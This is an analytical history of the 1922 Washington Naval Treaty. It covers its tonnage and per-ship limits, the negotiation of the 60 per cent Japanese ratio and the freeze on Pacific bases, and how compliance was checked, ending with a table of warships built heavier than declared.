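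The ceiling on total tonnage and the ceiling on each ship prevent different kinds of competition. With only the total in force, Japan could have used its 315,000 tons to build six ships of 52,500 tons instead of nine of 35,000. Lanchester's equations, extended to ships of unequal quality, show when the six larger ships would be the stronger fleet. If each ship has firepower f and can absorb damage t, a fleet of n ships has a fighting strength of f × t × n². If f and t both rise in proportion to displacement, the larger ships are 1.5 times as good on each count, and the two fleets are equally strong, since 1.5² × 6² = 9² = 81. Total tonnage would then measure strength exactly, and a limit on each ship would be unnecessary.

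Suppose that a ship 50% larger is 1.75 times as good in both firepower and protection, because its shells pierce armour that lighter shells cannot and its own armour keeps lighter shells out. The six larger ships would score 1.75² × 6², or about 110, against 81 for the nine smaller ones. The 1.75 is invented, but the navies behaved as though something like it were true. Capital ships had grown from the 20,000 tons of the American *Delaware* to over 40,000 in little more than a decade. If the treaty had limited only total tonnage, the first navy to build much larger ships would have forced the others to follow, and everyone's 35,000-ton ships would have lost their value long before they wore out.

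A limit on each ship with no limit on total tonnage has the opposite weakness, since Japan could have built fifteen or twenty ships of 35,000 tons. With both limits, the most powerful fleet Japan could legally build was nine such ships, and American planners could work that out in 1922. The other ceilings are also multiples of 35,000 tons, allowing fifteen full-sized ships each for the United States and Britain and five each for France and Italy. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their tonnage among more, smaller ships.

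Navies kept competing on design within the limit. The naval-history website Navy General Board points out that a warship's value also depends on its range, stability, seaworthiness and underwater protection, and that a 35,000-ton design had to compromise among these. The 16-inch limit on guns ruled out an especially disruptive choice, because a bigger gun could have made the armour of every existing battleship inadequate.

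### The building holiday and the replacement tables

Hughes had proposed a holiday of at least ten years in building capital ships. Beatty, worried about the shipyards, preferred to keep building at a slower pace. But rivals would then have had to argue over each new ship, whereas during a holiday, laying down any capital ship not listed in the treaty was a violation. The holiday also saved more money. According to Naval Gazing, it did terrible damage to the private British firms that built battleships, so Beatty had reason to worry.

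The treaty set a ten-year building holiday from 12 November 1921, with exceptions. Britain could immediately lay down two ships of up to 35,000 tons, but had to scrap four older ships once the new ones were complete. The United States could finish two ships of the *West Virginia* class in exchange for scrapping two old battleships. France and Italy, whose yards had built little during the war, could start replacements in 1927 and 1929, though Naval Gazing says neither did.

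After the holiday, a navy could replace each capital ship when it was twenty years old. The delegates also drew up a table for each country, listing the ships to lay down, complete and scrap each year until 1942. The United States and Britain would each lay down two ships a year from 1931 to 1939, except in 1933, 1935 and 1937, when each would lay down one. Japan would lay down one in each of those nine years.

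The tables kept the ratio roughly steady throughout the replacement period, as well as at its end. In 1936, for example, the United States and Britain would each have had eight modern ships and Japan five. Without a schedule, a navy could have stayed within its total and still gained a temporary lead by replacing all its old ships early. The tables also removed a source of suspicion, since the other governments expected a certain number of new ships to be started each year and had reason for alarm only if there were more. The parties also had to tell each other when they authorised and began each ship.

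### Ships kept and ships destroyed

The treaty lists by name the seventy ships that the navies could keep. Every other American, British and Japanese capital ship, whether complete or under construction, had to be disposed of. Because the ships were named, the first and largest reduction did not depend on settling disputes over tonnage. An observer needed only to know whether a ship such as the *Dreadnought* still existed. The tables name twenty-eight American ships for scrapping, thirteen of them unfinished, along with twenty completed British ships and sixteen Japanese ones. Four British and eight Japanese ships that were only planned also had to be dropped. Salmond's figure of thirty American ships appears to come from the original proposal and includes two that the Americans were later allowed to finish.

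A government could sink a surplus ship, break it up or turn it into a target, though it could keep only one target ship at a time. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, and the navy had six months from then, until February 1924, to make the ship useless for war. This meant removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments, torpedoes and radio, and either its side armour and conning tower or its engines. The navy had to complete the disposal within eighteen months of the treaty taking effect, by February 1925. The first stage mattered most to a rival, since a hull without turrets or fire control was no threat even if scrapping it was slow.

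When a new ship replaced an old one, the old ship went through the same scrapping stages, starting when the new one was completed. A navy could have left the new ship almost finished to keep both, so the drafters required scrapping to begin within four years of laying the new keel, even if the new ship was unfinished.

### Old ships and new technology

During the ten-year building holiday, navies would depend on ageing ships while submarines and aircraft improved. The treaty therefore let them add up to 3,000 tons to each capital ship for protection against air and submarine attack, as underwater bulges or thicker deck armour. It prohibited changes to the side armour and to the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns, except that France and Italy could fit thicker armour and larger guns. For the eighteen American ships, the allowance came to 54,000 tons, more than a new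 battleship.

Protection was hard to separate from fighting power. Naval Gazing observes that thicker decks also helped against shells falling steeply at long range, which the delegates seem not to have noticed. The Americans used the allowance for another purpose when they found they could not make good carriers out of the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* on 33,000 tons. They claimed the extra 3,000 for those ships, which then displaced about 36,000 tons, but the official lists still gave 33,000.

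The treaty is also unclear about whether a navy could raise the maximum angle of its guns, which increased their range without changing their calibre or number. Accounts differ on who read the rule strictly. According to Naval Gazing, the Americans first thought the treaty forbade this and the British did not. Braisted describes a bitter argument with Britain over a project to raise the angle of American guns. His account is based on the American navy's own papers and is probably the better guide here.

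For changes too large for such rules, the treaty provided a conference. The United States was to call the five powers together as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider amendments in view of "possible technical and scientific developments". That date fell in August 1931, three months before the holiday ended and the main replacement programme could begin, so governments could reconsider the size and number of battleships before spending money on them. Any party could also ask for an earlier conference if changed circumstances materially affected its naval security. But amendments needed every party's agreement. If technology helped one navy and hurt another, the first could refuse any change, leaving the second only the right to withdraw on notice.

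### What the text covered and what it left out

The drafters' best decisions were to limit items that were few, large and slow to build, and to name the ships instead of relying on a formula. The treaty also barred shipyards in the five countries from building ships above its limits for outside countries, and barred the parties from selling or giving their own warships to foreign navies. A party at war could not seize a warship that its yards were building for another country, as Britain had done in 1914 with two battleships ordered by Turkey, the *Agincourt* and the *Erin*. Both were on the treaty's list for scrapping.

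Some gaps came from the treaty's wording. It defined aircraft carriers as displacing more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards the carrier total. It banned preparing merchant ships for war in peacetime but let owners stiffen the decks to take 6-inch guns, which preserved much of the value of Britain's merchant fleet as a reserve of auxiliary cruisers. The American draft had prohibited making parts for a capital ship, including engines and guns, before the government concerned authorised the ship. The final treaty omitted this ban, so a navy could stockpile parts during the holiday to shorten its building time.

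The treaty deliberately set no limit on aircraft. The American draft had proposed none because commercial aeroplanes could easily be adapted for naval use. Salmond complained that the treaty restricted the battleship while leaving aircraft, its most formidable enemy, free to develop.

The treaty's largest gap was in smaller warships. The American draft would have allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons each of submarines, and Japan 270,000 and 54,000 tons. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, but France led the opposition. The British then refused any limit on the number of ships they could use to hunt submarines. They told the conference that during the war an average of nine or ten German submarines near their coasts had tied down at least three thousand anti-submarine craft. The final treaty capped the size and guns of cruisers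 but not their number, and it limited submarines and destroyers only through the general ceiling for other warships.

This removed the reason for measuring a whole navy by its capital-ship tonnage, since the tonnage of smaller ships no longer had to stay in proportion to it. On the day the treaty took effect, France formally declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to types of ship for which the treaty had not set them.

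## Setting the ratio and compensating the weaker party

The agreement to count capital ships left open how many tons of them each government could own. Hughes refused to set the shares by need. In his telegram to the ambassador in Tokyo, which the U.S. State Department later published, he wrote that basing a larger Japanese share on "general assumptions of national needs" would bring back competitive building. Any navy could describe its needs in a way that justified a larger share. Britain had colonies on every ocean, France had two coasts, and Italy imported its coal by sea. Hughes therefore proposed to base the shares on the existing fleets, which the delegates could measure, although they soon disagreed about how.

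### Hughes's opening offer

Hughes presented his plan on the opening day, 12 November 1921, as a list of ships instead of a set of percentages, and he began with his own country's. The United States would scrap the fifteen capital ships it was building and fifteen older ones. Britain would abandon its four "new Hoods" and scrap nineteen older ships, though some of these were already gone, according to a note in Harding and Hughes. Japan would give up the *Mutsu*, six other ships that it had begun or collected material for, ten older ships, and eight that existed only as plans. The last column shows what each government finally gave up, using figures from *Naval Treaties* (2012), a post by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on the blog Arms Control Wonk.

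| | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage in the offer | Tonnage finally given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 | about 771,000 |
| British Empire | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 | about 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 | about 415,000 |

Hughes offered to scrap nearly twice as much American tonnage as he asked Japan to scrap, and well over half of the 1.88 million tons to be scrapped under the plan belonged to unfinished ships. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* accordingly described the American total as tonnage "actual and potential". After the scrapping, the United States would have 500,650 tons, Britain 604,450 and Japan 299,700, or 60 per cent of the American total. Britain's fleet would shrink to match the American one as its old ships wore out,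 under permanent ceilings of 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan.

The list was harder to resist than a percentage would have been. Anyone who objected had to explain to a public tired of war taxes why a particular battleship should survive. In a foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Ernest May writes that the offer and its instant popularity surprised the admirals at the conference and left them powerless. Asada, who wrote the book's chapter on the Japanese navy, says the plan left Katō "dumbfounded" but he decided at once that Japan had to accept it. Katō told the conference that his government agreed in principle, then began to bargain over the details.

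### How to count an unfinished ship

Hughes counted the work already done on unfinished ships as part of existing strength. Press reports from Washington explained that a half-built ship counted for half its size. Hughes told Tokyo that on this basis the ratio of American to Japanese strength would be "nearer 10–5 than 10–6", so 60 per cent was generous. The tonnages in his proposal allow a rough check of that claim.

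| What counts | United States | Japan | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 459,528 | 63% |
| Finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 493,328 | 68% |
| Finished and unfinished ships, all at full weight | 1,346,390 | 748,628 | 56% |

In finished ships alone, Japan already had almost the 70 per cent of American tonnage that its admirals wanted. Including ships under construction lowers the figure, and it falls further if each unfinished ship counts only for the work done on it, because the American ships were closer to completion. If the American ships were half finished on average and the Japanese ones, apart from the *Mutsu*, were one-fifth finished, Japan's figure would be about 52 per cent. Those fractions are guesses, but they make Hughes's claim believable.

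There were reasonable arguments for both ways of counting. The United States had already paid for much of the work on its fifteen ships and could have had most of them at sea within two or three years. Under a rule that ignored them, Congress would have given up that investment for nothing. But Congress was reluctant to pay for finishing the ships, and half-built ships could not fight. The rule Hughes chose favoured the country with the most ships under construction, and he announced it before anyone else had proposed another.

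The *Mutsu* was the hardest ship to classify. The Americans counted it as unfinished, so they listed it for scrapping. Katō put the Japanese case in private talks with Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, in early December. American officials read from the unpublished minutes of those talks at a meeting in 1936, and Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what they read. Katō said that the ship had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under its own power and was now in commission. He added that scrapping it would be very unwelcome to the Japanese public, and that schoolchildren had been among those who gave money to build it.

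Hughes let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, one of the most modern battleships in the world, and Japan gave up the older *Settsu* instead. In the official statement of 15 December, which *Smaller Navies* reprinted, Hughes said that the exchange made a small difference in tonnage but a considerable difference in efficiency. Japan would have two ships designed after Jutland, while the United States and Britain would have one each. The treaty therefore let the United States finish two battleships, which Hughes described as about 90 per cent complete, and let Britain build two new ones.

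To offset Japan's keeping the 33,800-ton *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain added four modern ships totalling about 135,000 tons and scrapped six old ones totalling about 131,500. Their combined tonnage hardly changed, but their fleets became much newer. Under the original offer, each of the three navies would have had one post-Jutland ship. After the exchange, the United States and Britain would have three each and Japan two, so Japan kept the *Mutsu* but lost its equality in the newest type. The tonnage ceilings also rose by 5 per cent, to their final figures. The exchange preserved the ratio but gave up much of the money that the original offer would have saved.

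### Why Japan asked for 70 per cent and the Americans for 60

The Japanese navy had aimed at 70 per cent of American strength since 1907. In July 1921 its committee on arms limitation told Katō that the country "absolutely requires" at least that much. The figure was based on the kind of war that officers in both navies expected. The American fleet would cross the Pacific to cut Japan's sea trade, and the Japanese fleet would wait near home and try to destroy it in one battle, as it had destroyed the Russians at Tsushima. According to Asada, Japan obtained a confidential American plan for such an offensive in October 1920. From such intelligence, the naval staff in Tokyo concluded that the Americans believed they needed a superiority of at least three to two.

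By a common rule of the period, an attacking fleet needed 1.5 times the defender's strength. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, it would face odds of 1.43 to 1, and the attacker would fall just short. At 60 per cent the odds would be 1.67 to 1, more than the attacker needed. Katō Kanji, the admiral who opposed the treaty from inside the Japanese delegation, said that planners who started from the same premises were bound to reach the same conclusions, and that this was "precisely the reason" the United States tried to impose 60 per cent and Japan always demanded 70.

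In Lanchester's equations, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so the ten points between a 70 and a 60 percent ratio represent a larger difference in strength than in ships. If ten ships fight seven of equal quality until the seven are gone, √(100 − 49), or about 7.1, remain. If they fight six, √(100 − 36), or 8, remain. Cutting the smaller fleet from seven ships to six, a reduction of one-seventh, reduces its strength from 49 to 36, or by more than a quarter.

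Some Japanese planners expected to meet the American navy in two parts, beating the ships stationed in the Pacific before those from the Atlantic arrived. If the two parts were equal, a seventy per cent ratio would make the contest almost exactly even. Measuring a fleet's strength by the square of its number of ships, seven Japanese ships would have a strength of 49, against 25 + 25 = 50 for two groups of five American ships. Six Japanese ships would beat the first group but have only 3.3 ships left for the second.

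The two Katōs also disagreed about what a ratio of peacetime fleets was for. Katō Kanji argued that the United States, with its wealth and industry, could build warships quickly once a war began. Japan could not, so it needed a larger fleet at the start and a quick victory. The navy minister reasoned from the same facts that if American industry would decide a long war, no ratio Japan could obtain would make it safe. He held that "avoidance of war with America through diplomatic means" was the essence of national defence, and he valued good relations with Washington above ten more points of tonnage.

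For the Americans, 60 per cent matched both the General Board's earlier plan for a much larger fleet and the attacker's rule. American naval officers thought the figure was already generous to Japan. At Geneva in 1927, Hilary Jones told the Japanese that even 50 per cent would practically assure them of equality in their own waters, and that 70 per cent would destroy the balance. Hughes held firm for another reason, telling Katō that the United States could not go on making concessions after the sacrifices in its offer.

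No ratio could satisfy both sides, because a Japanese fleet larger than two-thirds of the American one would have defeated the American war plan, while a smaller one would have made the plan look workable. An agreement on tonnage alone would have required one government to accept that its navy could not do its job, so the delegates resolved the dispute by changing something other than tonnage.

### What distance did to the sum

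A ratio compares fleets in harbour, but the American ships would have to cross an ocean before they could fight. On a long voyage hulls fouled and machinery wore out, and damaged ships had a long way to go for repairs. Planners used a rule of thumb that a fleet lost about 10 per cent of its fighting strength for every 1,000 miles it moved from its base. Hawaii, the nearest American base that could support a battle fleet, is about 3,400 miles from Japan. By that rule, a fleet that left Hawaii with a strength of 10 would arrive with a strength of 10 × (1 − 0.34) = 6.6.

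Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, is about 1,400 miles from Japan. In 1921 neither Guam nor the Philippines had a dockyard and defences that could support the whole battle fleet. If the United States had built both at Guam, its fleet could have refitted there and arrived with a strength of 8.6. The table applies Lanchester's equations to each case.

| | American fleet from Hawaii (6.6) | American fleet from a fortified Guam (8.6) |
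|---|---|---|
| Japan has 6 | Americans win with 2.7 left | Americans win with 6.2 left |
| Japan has 7 | Japanese win with 2.3 left | Americans win with 5.0 left |

The left column shows why ten points mattered so much to naval staffs, since the winner changes between 60 and 70 per cent. But at 60 per cent the Americans would have had an advantage of only 6.6 to 6, far short of the three-to-two superiority they thought they needed, so by their own rules they would not have started the voyage. The right column shows that a base at Guam would have hurt Japan more than the lower ratio did. Japan needed 66 per cent of American tonnage to match a fleet arriving from Hawaii, and 86 per cent to match one arriving from Guam. Japan was therefore better off with 60 per cent and no American base at Guam than with 70 per cent and an American base there.

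The distance rule is crude, and small changes to it change the result. If the loss compounds, so that each thousand miles takes 10 per cent of the remaining strength, the fleet from Hawaii arrives at 70 per cent strength, and a Japanese fleet 70 per cent as large would match it. Jones's remark that 50 per cent would give Japan equality implies that he expected the Americans to lose half their strength on the way, not a third. On his figure, even a 60 per cent Japanese fleet would have won near home. Supply ships and floating docks would have reduced the loss, and nobody had tested the rule in a war between battle fleets. Whatever the exact loss, a nearby base would have removed most of it.

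Distance protected the Americans too. A Japanese fleet with a strength of 6 would have been reduced to about 4 by the time it reached Hawaii, where it would have faced an American fleet of 10. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk, concludes that the treaty made the home territories of both countries safe and gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

### Freezing the Pacific bases

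Katō did not present this calculation at the conference. He told Hughes and Balfour that he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent but did not want to argue on technical grounds because it would lead nowhere. He asked how he could justify 60 per cent to his own people. He said the proposed Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific would help, as would an agreement about fortifications, since news of American works on the Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan. Katō asked the United States to promise not to increase its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In exchange, Japan would not fortify Formosa (now Taiwan), the nearby Pescadores or the island of Ōshima.

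Hughes was wary of a ban at first because he thought the American people would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own territory. He also distinguished between a base, which could serve an attack, and a fortification that only defended an island. He suggested, as a personal idea, a weaker arrangement in which either country would notify the other if it wanted to fortify its Pacific islands, and the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement and build ships again. If the United States had fortified Guam under this rule, Japan would have had to either accept the base or give up the limit on American battleships. A flat ban was better for Japan, and Hughes eventually agreed to one on the condition that Japan accept it as part of a package with the Four-Power Treaty and the American ratio.

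In the resulting Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to leave fortifications and naval bases in the listed territories as they were on the day of signing. They could replace worn-out weapons but could not build new bases, enlarge repair yards or strengthen coastal defences. The American list covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands but not Hawaii. The British list covered Hong Kong and island possessions east of 110°E, apart from those near Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies about six degrees west of that line, so Britain could build a base there. The Japanese list grew from Katō's three islands or groups to six, with the Kuriles, the Bonins and the Ryukyu Islands added.

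Hawaii's removal from the list mattered a great deal to the American navy. By the planners' rule, a fleet crossing from San Francisco, about 4,500 miles from Japan, would have arrived with a strength of 5.5 out of 10, against 6 for the Japanese fleet. Keeping Hawaii preserved the near-even battle in the left column of the table, though Hughes lost the one-sided victory in the right column by giving up Guam.

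How much Hughes gave up depends on whether the United States would otherwise have built the bases. Maurer argues in The National Interest that Hughes made the trade because he believed, correctly, that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The discussion that Pell recorded in 1936 supports this argument. Admiral William Standley, the chief of naval operations, said that the United States had held the Philippines for thirty-eight years and failed to fortify them, and a general reported that the army considered the islands indefensible. By that reasoning, Japan gave up ten points of the ratio to prevent bases that the United States would not have built anyway.

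Japanese planners could not count on the United States refusing to pay for a dockyard at Guam, since it had also voted for sixteen capital ships. The trade worked because the United States did not expect to build the base and so gave up little, while Japan feared it would be built and valued the freeze on fortifications highly. An American official at the 1936 meeting who had read through the minutes concluded that Japan had earnestly desired the freeze and that the United States had agreed to it largely as a concession.

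Some American naval observers thought that Japan had got the better of the deal. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an article by a critic of the conference, describes the quarrel over six or seven as a "cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim. The timing of Katō's request gives this view some support, but he said privately that he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 per cent even if the Americans agreed about the bases, which does not read like a trick. Retired American officers also complained publicly that Article XIX had crippled the navy's ability to defend the Philippines. Officers in both countries believed that their diplomats had given too much away, which is some evidence that the bargain was reasonably balanced.

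### The telegrams the Americans read

During the conference, American codebreakers read the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation, which gave Hughes an advantage that Katō did not know about. The codebreakers worked for Herbert Yardley in a New York office that was secretly funded by the State and War Departments and later became known as the Black Chamber. The most revealing telegram, dated 28 November, contained Katō's fallback positions. If he could not get 70 per cent, he was to try for 65. If that failed too, he could accept 60, provided he obtained a guarantee to reduce Pacific defences or at least keep them as they were.

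Yardley later claimed much of the credit for the American success, but a 2010 article from the U.S. Naval Institute gives the codebreakers a smaller role. The telegrams confirmed press reports from Tokyo about what Japan would need in order to accept the ratio, so the information was not entirely new. Hughes did not get the 60 per cent figure from the decrypts either. He proposed it on the opening day, and soon after 17 November he told Tokyo that he regarded it as essential, before the Japanese government sent its fallback instructions.

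The decrypted Japanese telegrams may have mattered mainly because they kept Hughes from compromising. A negotiator who faced a firm demand for 70 per cent and feared a breakdown might have settled on 65, particularly as it was Tokyo's second choice. By the distance rule, a Japanese fleet of 6.5 would have almost matched the 6.6 left of an American fleet of 10 after the voyage from Hawaii. Having read the decrypts, Hughes knew that he could wait. He also knew that Tokyo wanted the freeze on bases in return for accepting 60 per cent, and not as the first of a series of demands, which made it safer to grant. Nobody can say whether he would have wavered without this knowledge, since he never showed much sign of wavering.

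### France and Italy

Hughes left France and Italy out of his opening plan. He explained that the war had affected their navies in extraordinary ways and that the conference could discuss their tonnage later. By the time it did, in mid-December, the three largest naval powers had settled their own shares and little was left to negotiate.

The French had stopped work on battleships during the war because their shipyards and arsenals were busy supplying the army. They therefore thought it unfair to be measured by their 1921 fleet, and their delegates asked for 350,000 tons, slightly more than Japan's final ceiling. Hughes wanted 175,000. He bypassed the delegates and appealed by telegram to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, who had returned to Paris. Briand accepted 175,000 tons for capital ships on condition that France would not have to make similar cuts in cruisers, destroyers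 and submarines.

By Hughes's principle, France did not do badly. The French capital ships on the treaty's list had about 30 per cent of the tonnage of finished American ships before scrapping, or 1.5 parts to 5. The Italian ships had 1.2 parts. The treaty gave each country 1.67 by tonnage, and as Salmond observed, neither had to destroy a ship at once, while the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped dozens. Italy gained the most. *Naval Ratio*, an Australian Press Association dispatch of December 1921, lists Italy's two conditions as a navy as large as France's and a limit as low as possible, and Italy obtained the first in full.

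Equality with Italy annoyed the French more than the size of their share did. France had colonies in Africa and Asia and coasts on both the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* pointed out that equal tonnage gave Italy an advantage, because the Iberian peninsula separates France's two coasts much more than the Italian peninsula separates Italy's. If each country had five modern ships and France kept two in the Atlantic, three French ships would face five Italian ones in the Mediterranean. By Lanchester's equations, Italy would win with four left.

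Hughes had no concession to offer France comparable to the one on Pacific bases, so France sought compensation in submarines. It demanded the same submarine tonnage that the American plan would have allowed the United States and Britain, the two largest naval powers, and would not accept less. Britain responded by refusing to limit its anti-submarine craft, which ended the attempt to cap smaller warships.

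Japan and France each received a concession for accepting a low share of battleships. Japan got a freeze on bases, which reduced what the three Pacific powers could threaten one another with and strengthened the limit on battleships. France was left free to build submarines, which added a threat and allowed all five navies to compete in the ships outside the limit. A concession to a dissatisfied party weakens an agreement much less if it is another restriction than if it is an exemption.

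### A procedure and its weak point

A negotiator could reuse most of these steps for another weapon. The party with the most to give up makes the first offer, in public, itemising the cuts and taking the largest itself. The parties base their shares on what each has on an agreed date, with a stated rule for counting unfinished items. If one party cannot give up a particular item, the others add comparable items of their own so that the shares stay the same. The weaker party then explains what it fears about being weaker, and the stronger party limits that specific thing instead of raising the weaker party's share. This limit applies only if the weaker party accepts the whole package, so that it cannot take the concession and keep bargaining over the ratio.

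The procedure depends on people judging their share by the likely results of a war, but many officers read it as a ranking of nations. Katō Kanji held that Japan, as a sovereign country, had a right to parity, so 70 per cent was already its greatest possible concession. He called the agreement an "unequal treaty", the Japanese term for the humiliating agreements that Western powers had forced on Japan in the nineteenth century, and believed that Britain and the United States had worked together to impose it. The navy minister cabled home that this coercion was a fantasy and that nobody in the delegation had even thought of it. The minister had good evidence, but Katō Kanji's argument about honour did not depend on where the American fleet could refuel.

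The treaty's article on capital ships tactfully gives tonnages instead of a ratio, but this made no difference, because anyone could divide Japan's 315,000 tons by the United States' 525,000 and get 60 per cent. Japanese newspapers attacked the delegates for failing to hold out for 70 per cent. The freeze on bases would have been the best answer to this criticism, but it was much harder to explain. It had no number attached, and the minister could hardly boast in public that he had made it easier for Japan to defeat the American fleet while he was trying to improve relations with the United States.

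The way Katō Tomosaburō reached the decision made it harder to defend afterwards. Japanese institutions normally worked by consensus, but Asada describes him as ignoring or overruling his naval advisers. By the time Katō Kanji went behind his back and had a dissenting telegram sent to the naval staff, the minister had already used a private channel to secure the approval of the government and of Admiral Tōgō, the victor of Tsushima. Acting quickly and secretly got the treaty signed but did not win over the officers who would have to live with it. Yardley gave them another grievance in 1931, when he published a book from which Japanese readers learned that the Americans had known their delegates' final terms.

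While still in Washington, Katō considered having civilians serve as navy ministers, so that no admiral would again have to overrule his own service. He became prime minister in June 1922 and died in August 1923, before he could carry out the reform. In a review of Asada's later book on the Japanese navy, The Japan Society notes that the failure to win a 70 per cent ratio had by then alienated a large section of naval opinion, and that the naval staff and the navy ministry began to fight each other after Katō's death.

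## Checking compliance, and the record of cheating

Officers who resented their country's share had a reason to build more than it allowed, and the treaty gave the other governments no right to inspect. It set up no inspectorate and no commission to hear complaints. Each government told the others what it was building, and the others checked those reports against whatever they could learn themselves.

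### What governments had to report

The duty to report applied to capital ships and aircraft carriers. A government had to name the ship it was replacing and give the dates on which it authorised the new one, laid its keel and completed it. It also had to give the new ship's standard displacement, length and breadth at the waterline, and average draught (the depth of hull below the water), and repeat the measurements when the ship was complete.

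An observer can roughly estimate displacement from those dimensions by multiplying length × breadth × draught by the fraction of that box the hull fills and by the density of seawater. But governments did not have to report the fraction. A heavy cruiser's hull fills a little over half the box, and an observer who guesses 0.50 when the true figure is 0.56 will underestimate displacement by 11 per cent.

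Governments also did not have to report armour, engines or speed. The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, but its reporting rules did not cover them, so the figures in circulation came from each navy's own announcements. The London treaty of 1930 closed this gap by requiring governments to report the measurements of smaller warships and the calibre of their largest gun. The London treaty of 1936 required governments to give notice before they began building a ship. Shipping Wonders of the World, a British magazine of the time, called this one of the conference's outstanding achievements and admitted that earlier efforts to make the powers disclose their programmes had been "only partly successful".

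### Attachés, newspapers, budgets and codes

Navies posted officers to their embassies as attachés, who visited shipyards by arrangement, usually in exchange for a similar visit, talked to shipbuilders and collected photographs. An attaché could count guns and estimate a hull's length, but he could not weigh a ship or tell how thick its armour was once the plates were in place. Because Japan cut back such visits in the 1930s, the Americans suspected it was hiding something, but they did not learn what.

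Newspapers covered launches, which were public ceremonies, and annual reference books such as *Jane's Fighting Ships* printed photographs and plans of every navy's ships. These books mostly took ships' weights from what each navy announced, so a false figure soon appeared in all of them and looked better confirmed than it was.

Budgets revealed least about the governments most inclined to cheat. Legislatures voted the money for warships, and some members questioned the spending, as Commander Bellairs did in London. This was a good check on the American, British and French navies, but no check on Italy's after Mussolini subdued its parliament in the 1920s, or on Germany's after 1933. Japan's parliament still debated naval spending, but in 1937 the navy hid part of the cost of two battleships by requesting money for three destroyers and a submarine that it did not intend to build.

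Codebreaking revealed more. The Black Chamber closed in 1929, but the American navy had its own codebreakers, who read much of the Japanese fleet's radio traffic during the treaty years. In 1936 they learned from reports of the battleship *Nagato*'s trials that the rebuilt ship could exceed 26 knots, nearly three knots more than the Americans had assumed, and American designers allowed for this in their next battleships. But codebreakers could read only what the Japanese sent by radio, and a shipyard seldom had reason to transmit a ship's weight. Washington also could not confront Tokyo with a decrypted message without revealing its source.

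### Declared and actual weights

None of the five navies built a secret capital ship while the treaty was in force, but several built ships heavier than they admitted. The table gives standard displacement in tons. Accounts differ by a few hundred tons for some ships, partly because some authors use metric tons.

| Ship or class | Agreement that applied | Limit per ship | Declared | Actual | Actual against declared | Actual against limit |
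|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* class, Japanese cruisers | Washington | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,250–11,633 | 12–16% over | 12–16% over |
| *Takao* class, Japanese cruisers | Washington | 10,000 | 9,850 | 11,350 | 15% over | 14% over |
| *Mogami* class, Japanese cruisers | Washington and London (1930) | 10,000 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% over | 10% over |
| *Zara* class, Italian cruisers | Washington | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,326–11,712 | 13–17% over | 13–17% over |
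| *Akagi* and *Kaga*, Japanese carriers, as completed | Washington | 33,000 | 26,900 | 26,900 to about 29,500 | 0–10% over | under |
| *Kaga* as rebuilt, 1935 | Washington and London (1930) | 33,000 | 26,900 | 38,200 | 42% over | 16% over |
| *Littorio*, Italian battleship | Washington, when begun | 35,000 | 35,000 | about 41,000 | 17% over | 17% over |
| *Scharnhorst*, German battleship | Anglo-German agreements, 1935 and 1937 | 35,000 | 26,000 | about 32,000 | 23% over | under |
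| *Bismarck*, German battleship | Anglo-German agreements, 1935 and 1937 | 35,000 | 35,000 | about 41,700 | 19% over | 19% over |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, American carriers | Washington | 33,000, or 36,000 on the American reading | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% over | 9% over, or none |
| *Nelson* and *Rodney*, British battleships | Washington | 35,000 | no known discrepancy | about 34,000 | – | 3% under |
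| *Dunkerque*, French battleship | Washington | 35,000 | no known discrepancy | 26,500 | – | 24% under |
| *Pensacola* class, American cruisers | Washington | 10,000 | no known discrepancy | 9,100 | – | 9% under |

Germany had not signed the Washington treaty. In 1935 it agreed with Britain to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage, and in 1937 it accepted the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. That limit no longer applied to Germany or Italy when they completed the *Bismarck* and the *Littorio* in 1940, so the offence was building the ships under a false tonnage while the limit still applied.

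Understating a ship's weight could help a country even when the ship was within the limit for its type, because the ship then used up less of the country's total tonnage. Germany gained in this way from the *Scharnhorst* under its 35 per cent limit. Japan gained from the *Mogami* class, because the 1930 treaty capped its total tonnage of cruisers with smaller guns. It declared the four ships at 8,500 tons each, or 34,000 tons in all, but they really weighed about 44,000. The hidden 10,000 tons was more than the declared weight of another cruiser.

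### Deliberate breaches, accidents and disputed clauses

The Italian navy deliberately broke the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers. Its staff wanted eight 8-inch guns, a speed of at least 32 knots and side armour 200 millimetres thick, but the designers found that no ship within the limit could have all three. The naval command let them exceed it but told them to save weight wherever they could. The designers reduced the armour to 150 millimetres and left out the planned torpedo tubes, but the *Zara* class was still at least 1,300 tons over the limit.

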